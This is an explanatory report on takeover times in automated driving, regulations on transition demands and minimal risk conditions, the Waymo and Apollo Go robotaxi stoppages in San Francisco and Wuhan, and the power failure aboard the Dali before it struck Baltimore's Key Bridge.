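In the most recent systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) examined 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to all situations. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's analysis. Test vehicles usually carry trained safety drivers who are supposed to be watching the road, so the difference doesn't show that real drivers are quicker than people in simulators.

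### Why an average is a poor design target

In most experiments, a few drivers take much longer than the rest to take back control, and they are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the others, a car that allowed only the average time would give about 41% of these drivers too little time. About 5% would need more than 7 seconds, and one in 125 would need more than 10.

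These drivers were in no immediate danger, so some could probably have responded faster. But the calculation shows that an average of under four seconds is a poor guide to how many people would miss a deadline.

Average takeover times can leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremely rare delays, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish a safe time budget.

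De Winter and colleagues found that the median driving time in these experiments was 36 minutes, including practice, so most participants don't have time to become very tired or bored. They also criticise the continued use of 5- and 7-second time budgets after earlier work had shown that some drivers would crash. They think these budgets suit researchers because they make the task exciting but still let most participants complete it.

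### More time, slower responses and better control

People respond more slowly when they have more time, but usually use only part of the extra time. Liang et al. list experiments by Gold et al., Dogan et al. and Wu et al. that show this pattern.

| Experiment | Speed | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (2013) | 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
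| | | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Dogan (2021) | 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| | | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Wu (2024) | 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Gold's drivers had two more seconds with the longer time budget. They took 0.8 seconds longer to respond, which left 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues explain the slower response by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking control.

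A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of trouble. The 51-study analysis associates shorter takeover times with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations make drivers respond quickly and also leave them less room to manoeuvre, so the association doesn't mean that responding quickly causes crashes.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the time budgets researchers recommended left drivers an average of 6 seconds after the takeover, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of a sufficient time budget may therefore come after the driver's first action.

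Liang and colleagues also suggest that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then gradually decline once it is longer than necessary. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm or find it annoying. But the proposed curve is qualitative and combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high after the peak, so the curve is a weak argument against giving drivers plenty of time.

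### Failures without a warning

Drivers received a takeover request in 93% of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. De Winter and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because automation often fails to recognise the problem. They cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions on which automated test vehicles returned to manual control. In three-quarters of them, the human had intervened first.

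In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested how 20 people responded to failures on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. The participants drove with their hands off the wheel, and a safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, first with an urgent warning and later without one. The 18 participants whose video survived all steered back, with reaction times between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, and they were slower without the warning.

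These responses were very fast, but the researchers triggered a drift only when the driver was paying attention and no other vehicle was close. Several cars still crossed the lane marking with one wheel. Some drivers steered so strongly that the safety driver helped to steady the car. Afterwards, eight of the 18 said the system, not the driver, had been responsible for driving.

Drivers supervising automation may also be slow to act on hazards outside the car. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually.

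When a car steers the wrong way, the driver can see the error and has a reason to correct it. But a car that has failed to detect an obstacle keeps driving normally, and until shortly before the collision it looks much like a car that is about to brake.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Volvo researchers studied this second situation in three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a car that seemed almost perfect for half an hour, and then they had to avoid a stationary object themselves. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

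*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed those 76 drives in more detail. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A driver hidden in the back seat operated the car, so that participants believed the automation was driving. The researchers had told participants that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they had to intervene. Sixty learned this in classroom training, and the other 16 from written instructions.

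At the end of the half hour, an inflatable car or a garbage bag stood in the lane:

1. About 11 seconds before reaching the object, the driver could see it for the first time from the top of a rise.
2. At about 8 seconds, the vehicle in front hid it again.
3. At about 3 seconds, the vehicle in front changed lanes and the object reappeared, 60 metres ahead. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

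The researchers told 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and 28 of them were doing so shortly before the object came into view. Nine of the 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off. The requirement didn't make drivers steer earlier either. Keeping hands on the wheel might help more if the car suddenly steered the wrong way, which this experiment did not test.

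Noticing something unexpected was not enough to prevent a crash. Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to identify when each driver first appeared to do so. Drivers who trusted the car to handle the situation noticed a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, about the same as those with little trust. But the trusting drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and nearly half never steered.

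All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust. Almost all of the 21 said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. In Landman's terms, they had noticed a conflict but kept a frame in which the car would deal with it. Pipkorn and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle grow larger in their view before they act.

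The drivers reported their trust after the event, and having just crashed may have affected their answers. Expectation also can't fully explain the crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour, although their eyes were on the object at the end.

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes a later experiment that changed the drivers' task. In it, 33 people used a simulated automated system that let them read or use a phone. The same kind of obstacle appeared after half an hour, but the car issued a take-over request 9 or 18 seconds before reaching it. Drivers had to hold down two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive.

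None of the drivers crashed, and they took about the same time to put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation after either request to take over. Those who received the earlier request started braking sooner. Fifteen people who steered themselves while adaptive cruise control managed their speed also avoided the obstacle.

The request gave drivers time to prepare and made it clear that they were now responsible, and the experiment can't separate these effects. None of the 33 drivers crashed, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. Even so, the comparison with Victor's drivers suggests that someone who has been reading and then gets a clear, early request may be safer than someone who has been watching the road but expects the car to act.

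### Stress during a takeover

The driving studies provide less direct evidence about startle than the pilot experiments do. Liang and colleagues note that very short time budgets can provoke overreactions, and that high arousal may temporarily offset sleepiness but impair performance when excessive. But takeover time alone can't show whether a driver who brakes violently after a five-second warning was startled or had no gentler way to avoid a crash.

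Heart rate and other bodily signals could help predict takeover time, but Liang and colleagues consider the evidence for this still emerging. Movement and other interference can distort the signals, so a car that used them might misjudge how much time a stressed driver needs.

An alarming message can also prompt more people to take over than a quieter fault does. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) exposed 38 people in a simulated automated car to two screen failures. The turn signals silently disappeared from the displays in one, and a ransomware message appeared in the other, as if the car had been hacked. More drivers took over and stopped their other task after the ransomware message. After either failure, those who took over steered less steadily than the automation had.

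This doesn't isolate the effect of stress, because the ransomware message was also much easier to notice. Isolating it would require two equally visible warnings, one more frightening than the other, followed by the same hazard. Like the pilots, drivers may also react less strongly in a simulator than they would to real danger.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international regulation for a Level 3 system, and it covers automated lane keeping. It originally limited cars to 60 km/h and a single lane, but later amendments allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*). The United States has no equivalent federal regulation.

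The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and it gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. The automation normally keeps driving during that time. If the driver hasn't taken over by then, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops, usually in its own lane. The braking should normally be no harder than 4 m/s². If the car or the automation fails severely, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

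| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At the higher speed, the car travels more than half a kilometre between the request and the stop. The amendments raised the speed limit, which made the same ten seconds much harder for the automation because it has to drive safely over a longer distance.

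Ten seconds is a reasonable time to allow many drivers to take back control. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that all participants switched off the automation within that time. But a takeover may also require the driver to understand a complicated junction or avoid another vehicle. Hua and colleagues conclude that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that city traffic, sudden obstacles or absorbing tasks may require longer.

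Drivers may still intervene when a car begins to stop itself after an unanswered request to take over. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of this period. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car was performing, and this was the main reason they intervened. A driver who steers out of the lane while the car is slowing may hit a vehicle in the next one. Karakaya found that a display that takes account of traffic in neighbouring lanes can reduce this risk.

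Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person who may have to take over from an authorised self-driving car is called the "user-in-charge". That person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. After the car issues a transition demand, this protection continues until the transition period ends or the person takes control. The period must be long enough for someone to prepare and take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

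The Act therefore treats the driver as still getting ready during the transition period, rather than already at fault. This fits the experiments, in which people need several seconds to put down a device, look around and reach for the wheel. A driver who ignores the demand loses this protection when the period ends, even though the car must still stop safely.

When Hua and colleagues wrote their report in August 2025, the UN was also drafting a broader regulation for automated driving that covered city roads and more complex traffic. The draft required manufacturers to make a documented safety case, run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles performed after sale. In a safety case, a manufacturer can be required to show why the drivers of its cars would have enough time to respond to the particular failures those cars might have, which a rule setting a fixed number of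 seconds does not require.

### What ten seconds cover

The ten-second period works only if the automation can keep driving while the person gets ready. It does not mean that the car will detect every hazard ten seconds ahead, which at 130 km/h would require sensors that could reliably identify an obstacle 361 metres away. De Winter and colleagues doubted that cars could do this even at 233 metres. They also asked why a car that had detected such an obstacle would hand control to a distracted person in a dangerous situation instead of braking by itself.

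| Situation | Does the driver get ten seconds? |
|---|---|
| The car approaches an exit or roadworks marked on its map | Yes, because it can make the request early |
| One component fails, but the remaining ones can drive the car | Yes, if they can continue safely for that long |
| An object appears three seconds ahead | No, the car must brake or steer by itself |
| A severe failure leaves the car unable to continue safely | Not necessarily, because it may have to start stopping at once |
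| The car does not detect an obstacle or its own steering error | No, because it makes no request |

BMW accepted much of this division in its own guidelines. In *BMW's Safety Guidelines for the Testing and Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, Daman, Götze and colleagues state that the automation must recognise limits that leave the driver no time to take over safely and reduce the risk itself. If a component fails, the rest of the system has to compensate or keep the car safe long enough for the driver to respond. The car can gain time by slowing down or avoiding lane changes.

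A car that has lost too much of its automation can't perform a normal minimal risk manoeuvre. Karakaya distinguishes this manoeuvre from a failure mitigation strategy, a more basic vehicle function that stops the car after a rare catastrophic failure. This function needs brakes, power and some control of direction that do not depend on the failed part. Without them, the driver may be warned too late to act.

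Undetected failures are harder to handle because the car triggers neither the ten-second rule nor the planned stop. In a Level 2 car, the driver remains responsible for noticing the problem, and Victor's experiments show that looking at it may not be enough. In Britain, the user-in-charge of an authorised self-driving car has no duty to watch the road and keeps their legal protection if the car doesn't ask them to take over. This is fairer to the user, but it doesn't help the car avoid an obstacle. The car needs another way to detect its mistake, such as an independent emergency braking system that uses different sensors.

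## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic: San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi has no driver who can take back control. It can get help only from people working remotely, each of whom serves many cars. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, which means the automation must reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone in the car. Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In each case, many cars from a single fleet stopped on the same evening, some of them in the middle of traffic.

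### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Fortune (2025) described videos of robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company. Some cars stayed stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped inside the junction, and human drivers had to swerve around them.

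Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But occasionally a car requests confirmation from a person before it goes. The blackout set off so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

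Waymo didn't say how many requests its cars sent, how long they waited or how many blocked a road. So the 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but they don't give a success rate.

As the outage went on, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

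### How remote assistance works and why it overloads

In remote assistance, a person advises the car and the car does the driving. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, report that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote staff do not "control, steer, or drive" its vehicles. A confirmation request goes roughly like this:

1. The car reaches a situation in which its software is not confident enough to proceed, and it sends a request.
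2. The request waits until an assistant is free.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and confirms the car's plan or suggests another.
4. The software decides whether it can safely follow the advice, and the car either moves or keeps waiting.

In teleoperation, by contrast, a remote person drives the car with a wheel, pedals and live video. This requires a faster and steadier connection.

A company can run a large fleet with a small group of assistants because cars seldom need help at the same time. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 on duty at any given moment. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same problem within minutes.

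In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has ten assistants. Each request takes one assistant 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars send eight requests a minute on an ordinary evening and 26 during a blackout.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Possible answers per minute | Requests waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 8 | 20 | 0 | Almost none |
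| Blackout | 26 | 20 | 120 | 6 minutes |
| Blackout, and each answer takes 45 seconds | 26 | 13.3 | 253 | 19 minutes |
| Blackout, but cars ask half as often | 13 | 20 | 0 | Almost none |

In the second row, demand exceeds capacity by only 30%, but after 20 minutes a car waits six minutes for an answer that takes half a minute. If the jams make each scene harder to judge, so that answers take 45 seconds, the wait more than triples. The example assumes that requests arrive evenly. It also leaves out that a waiting car can block others, which may then need help too.

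In the timing condition, this wait comes before the assistant notices the problem, so quicker or calmer assistants would hardly shorten it. The company can either employ more assistants or have its cars request help less often. At 26 requests a minute, it would need at least 13 assistants to keep up, and three of them would have little to do for most of the year.

Waymo chose to reduce the cars' requests for confirmation. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". The company had already trained more than 25,000 first responders, and it promised to revise that training and its emergency plans.

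If the cars ask assistants less often, the assistants have fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often assistants had been correcting the cars at dark signals, and Waymo did not publish that figure.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, so the cars couldn't receive advice. The assistants might have reached the cars but had no suggestion that the software would accept. Or the company might have handled the queue badly, making delays even longer than a shortage of assistants alone would. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third cause best, though it doesn't say how the company sorted the requests.

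Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. When this happens, answering requests in the order they arrive can be useless, because the car whose request came first may be unable to move until someone frees the car ahead of it. An assistant would need to see the whole jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

### Stay in the car or step into traffic

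On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

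Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) says the cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

A passenger on an ordinary street could simply get out. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, an Associated Press report in Courthouse News, describes one robotaxi that stopped just after turning a corner. Its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, then opened the door and left.

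Other cars had stopped on Wuhan's ring roads, which are elevated roads with fast traffic and no traffic lights. The doors there opened too, but some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police. *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal, 2026) describes one man whose car stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into his journey. He needed more than a dozen calls over half an hour to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out safely.

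City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a woman stranded on an elevated road. Before it stopped, her car had been warning of a problem and advising her not to open the door. The company promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come an hour and a half later, and passing traffic police eventually rescued her. The report also describes a video in which a car's emergency line repeatedly hung up on a passenger.

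The passengers had no training and no controls to operate, and staying in the car and getting out were both dangerous. A driver who doesn't expect a stationary car may hit it from behind while the passenger is inside. A passenger who gets out loses the protection of the car body and has to cross moving traffic, perhaps to reach a road edge with no room for pedestrians. Passengers also can't be sure that the car will stay still while they climb out.

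This choice depends heavily on how long the car will stay there. The risk of sitting in a traffic lane builds up every minute, whereas a passenger takes the risk of crossing once. Waiting is probably best if help is five minutes away, but if it is two hours away, a passenger might do better to leave during a gap in the traffic, or at least to call the police at once. The promise of help in five minutes therefore encouraged people to wait, and it may have delayed the calls that eventually got some of them out.

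Customer service apparently knew little about the scale of the failure. A representative told a reporter that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into the matter only with a vehicle number. A help line that handles each car separately is likely to fail when the fleet does, because stranded passengers all call at once and staff may not know that the cases are connected.

Police officers went out with Apollo Go staff to give passengers help that the car and the help line had not provided. In at least one case they brought a driver who could move the car, so the passenger no longer had to choose between sitting in a traffic lane and walking across it.

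### The cause and the regulators' response

Wuhan police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, a city transport bureau official said the findings would be made public. But by 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

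The most common explanation, plausible but unconfirmed, is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped together. Wang (2026) quotes Zhu in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* and reports that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue". A lost connection would explain both the message and the number of cars that stopped together, but so would a failure of the servers themselves.

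Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that later in April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own operations, and that China stopped issuing new Level 4 licences (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The freeze prevented companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities, but Baidu's competitors kept running their services.

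By late July, officials were issuing permits again. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, another Chinese developer, had received a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only in outlying areas with simpler roads. FintecDaily reported that passengers in one district could complete trips, while those in another waited a long time without finding a car.

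In August the industry ministry also announced a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

A clause in the June draft is directly relevant to Wuhan. If communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the on-board system must carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself rather than leave the problem to remote staff. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the incident, describes the clause, but China Daily's summary of the final standard does not mention it. If the final standard kept the clause, its effect will depend largely on what counts as "reasonable", since a developer could argue that stopping in the lane qualifies.

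### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The industry's own definition leaves room for that argument because it is loose and does not rule out stopping in a traffic lane. SAE J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as something a vehicle reaches "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". It adds that how a Level 4 system achieves this will vary with the failure, the conditions the system is designed for, and the situation on the road.

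Smith's proposal, set out in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary, is to split the term in two:

- The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of its automation, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The limits of the automation don't count.

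If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard makes the road impassable, a car can't reach the shoulder no matter how good its software is. Stopping in the lane is attainable, and no one should expect more. The car that loses its sensors in a deer strike also reaches the attainable condition when it stops in its lane, but its automation has failed because it should be expected to do more, even if stopping there was the best option left.

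Smith mainly argues that the present definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a particular system can manage, then a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it. Level 4 means reliably achieving that condition without a human, so every car that reliably stops would qualify, and Level 3 would disappear. Smith would therefore require the car, at a minimum, to stop outside any active traffic lane unless the surroundings, or a fault in the vehicle apart from its automation, prevent it. Poor design wouldn't lower the requirement, so a car without adequate backup power would still have to get out of the lane when its main supply failed.

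Smith acknowledges that the proposal has a weakness because the automation is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a car designed from the start to drive itself. Still, the distinction gives a fairly clear answer in both cities.

In San Francisco, human drivers crossed the junctions and Waymo's cars did so thousands of times, so the junctions were generally passable. A car that waited in one for an answer did not reach the expected condition. In Wuhan, at least some of the cars could still move mechanically. Police had one driven away, and a passenger in another told Jiemian News that his car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. Unless those roads had nowhere to pull in, the cars should have left the lane, and their failure to do so was a failure of the automation or its supporting systems.

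Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. That reclassification would matter because Level 3 relies on a driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, allows a stopped vehicle to resume operation only after a human has interacted with the system. A minimal risk condition is the state with the least risk available in the situation. That risk may still be high, and they stress that the condition is not necessarily safe.

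### The case for stopping

*When Stopping Fails* collects incidents in which a stopped vehicle caused trouble. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over, as they should, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026 a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting.

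Tandon and colleagues conclude that driverless cars need to do more than avoid people. They should also recognise police and firefighters, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. One system they cite correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, although only under controlled conditions.

Their collection can't show how often stopping does more harm than good, because they chose cases in which something went wrong and, as they acknowledge, companies and agencies report such incidents inconsistently. Some of the cases are also failures to stop, such as cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. In another case, a human driver hit a pedestrian and an automated vehicle then dragged the person. They attribute the additional harm to a sudden stop, but the dragging happened while the car was moving. If anything,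 this case supports stopping and staying put until someone has looked under the car.

The paper accepts that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. A moving car with faulty sensors or software could hit a pedestrian at full speed. A stationary car can still be hit, but other drivers have a chance to see and avoid it. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily similarly defended the Wuhan stoppage as a protective response to an unexpected fault. More than 100 cars stopped that night, some on fast roads, and police reported no injuries. If the cars had kept driving with a serious software fault, the outcome might have been much worse.

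This defence is convincing when the car can no longer see or steer, but weak when it has lost only its connection to a remote adviser. If that is what happened in Wuhan, the cars could still detect the traffic around them, and slowing down and leaving the lane would usually have been safer than stopping in it. A car therefore needs to be able to distinguish between these failures and reach the roadside without outside help. More remote guidance, one of the remedies in *When Stopping Fails*, would not have helped a car that had lost its connection. A car that could follow a police officer's gestures might have been easier to clear from the road.

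### Restarting a stopped fleet

Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work suggesting that engineers should judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles enter it, how dangerous the stopping place is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. All three get worse when many cars stop together, and resolving the situation takes longer the more cars there are because the same people have to deal with all of them.

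In another invented example, a city has five recovery crews, and each needs ten minutes per car. If ten cars stop, the crews clear them in 20 minutes, and the average car blocks the road for 15. If 100 cars stop, the last ones wait 200 minutes, and the average is 105. Ten times as many cars therefore block the road for 70 times as long in total, 10,500 minutes instead of 150. A safety assessment that covers only one car at a time would miss most of this risk.

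Each restart also takes skill. Kröger and Brettin, writing about private cars, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might stop, from flash ice to a lost radio connection. The remote operator has to work out which of them applies, whether the cause has gone, and whether the car should rejoin the traffic, move somewhere safer or stay where it is. The operator may be looking after several vehicles with incomplete data, and may have had almost nothing to do beforehand. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely, at least until operators gain experience.

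Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements in EU, German or Swiss rules for returning an automated vehicle to traffic or for removing one whose fault persists. EU regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, and it leaves the details to the manufacturer's manual. Germany allows a remote operator to approve or suggest a manoeuvre. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't move itself away.

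The Swiss rule seems cautious, and it is the only one that still works if the connection has failed. A remote operator can't approve a manoeuvre for a disconnected car, so someone has to travel to each vehicle through the traffic jam that the stopped cars have caused.

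## A ship without power near a bridge: the Dali

A container ship has no brakes and coasts once its engine stops, whereas a robotaxi that loses its connection can still brake. On 26 March 2024 the Dali, a 300-metre container ship leaving Baltimore for Sri Lanka, lost electrical power about 975 metres from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. It hit one of the main piers 4 minutes and 9 seconds later. The bridge collapsed, killing six people who had been repairing potholes on its roadway.

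The ship and its cargo weighed about 112,000 tonnes. The engine ran for just the first eight seconds of those four minutes, yet the ship slowed only from 8.9 knots (16 km/h) to 6.4, and mud under the bow may have caused some of that slowing. Without an engine the ship could not stop in time, so the 21 crew and two local pilots on board had to try to steer it past the pier. Pilots direct a ship through waters they know while its master stays in command.

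### How power, propulsion and steering depended on one another

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) explains how one electrical fault disabled both the engine and the rudder. Diesel generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. One of two transformers lowered the voltage for a second switchboard, which supplied the lights and most of the pumps. Circuit breakers on either side of each transformer could connect or disconnect it.

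The main engine turned the propeller directly, but it needed electric pumps to supply cooling water and oil. Electric pumps also moved the rudder. A rudder works by deflecting water, and at low speed it depends heavily on the stream from the propeller, so losing the engine weakened the steering even when the rudder could move.

After a blackout, much of this equipment could recover automatically:

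- The spare transformer would take over in about 10 seconds if its breakers were in automatic mode.
- An emergency generator, which powered a third steering pump, had to come on within 45 seconds under international rules.
- The two main steering pumps would restart as soon as low-voltage power returned.
- The engine's cooling pumps would restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned.

A person then had to restart the main engine by moving its control lever to "stop" and back again.

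The engine's safety system shut it down when the cooling-water pressure fell. This protected the engine but left the ship without propulsion in a narrow channel. The bridge team had six seconds to cancel the shutdown by pressing a button, which would have kept the engine running at about the same speed. The NTSB thought it unrealistic to expect them to do this in the dark, with many alarms sounding at once.

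The setting dated from the ship's construction. The builder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, said the original owner had asked for an engine that met the rules of a particular classification society, a private body that sets and checks engineering standards for ships. Those rules required the shutdown. When the owner later chose another society that did not require it, the builder kept the shutdown but made it possible to cancel. The engine's designer told investigators that it had never "specified or encouraged" the setting.

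### From the first blackout to the impact

| Time (am) | Seconds after first blackout | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | 0 | Low-voltage power fails and all the steering pumps stop. |
| 1:25:08 | 8 | The main engine shuts down. |
| 1:25:58 | 58 | The electrician reconnects the transformer by hand. The lights and two steering pumps return. |
| 1:25:59 | 59 | The senior pilot phones ashore to have the bridge closed. |
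| 1:26:10 | 70 | The emergency generator comes on, 25 seconds late. |
| 1:26:12 | 72 | The pilot orders the rudder 20 degrees to the left. |
| 1:27:04 | 124 | High-voltage and low-voltage power both fail. The third steering pump keeps running on emergency power. |
| 1:27:07 | 127 | A standby generator restores high-voltage power automatically. |
| 1:27:36 | 156 | The electrician restores low-voltage power through the other transformer. |
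| 1:27:56 | 176 | An engineer restarts the generators' fuel pump by hand. |
| 1:28:21 | 201 | Police stop traffic at both ends of the bridge. |
| 1:29:09 | 249 | The ship hits the pier. The pier collapses 13 seconds later. |

A loose signal wire caused the first blackout. During construction, someone had fitted the wire's label too close to its tip, so the wire could not go all the way into its terminal and only rested against the clamp inside. When it lost contact, a breaker opened as if a person had switched it off, so the monitoring system registered nothing abnormal and gave no warning. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy compared the search for the wire to "hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

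The wire belonged to a backup transformer that the crew had not used for at least seven months until the day before the accident. They switched to it while recovering from a blackout in port, which began when a crew member closed the wrong exhaust damper. The transformer restored power, but it contained the fault that caused the blackout near the bridge. Ships commonly switch between transformers about twice a year, and Synergy, the company that managed the Dali and supplied its crew, required this after the accident.

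The emergency generator was probably late because of a switch on its radiator damper, a set of slats that lets cooling air through. The generator would not start until the switch detected that the damper was open. In later tests the generator came on within 45 seconds, so investigators could not establish what had delayed it.

### The manual breakers and the wrong pump

The day after the accident, investigators found both transformer breakers in manual mode. Neither the builder nor Synergy had a rule about which mode to use, so the choice was up to the crew. With the breakers in automatic mode, the spare transformer would have ended the first blackout after about 10 seconds instead of 58.

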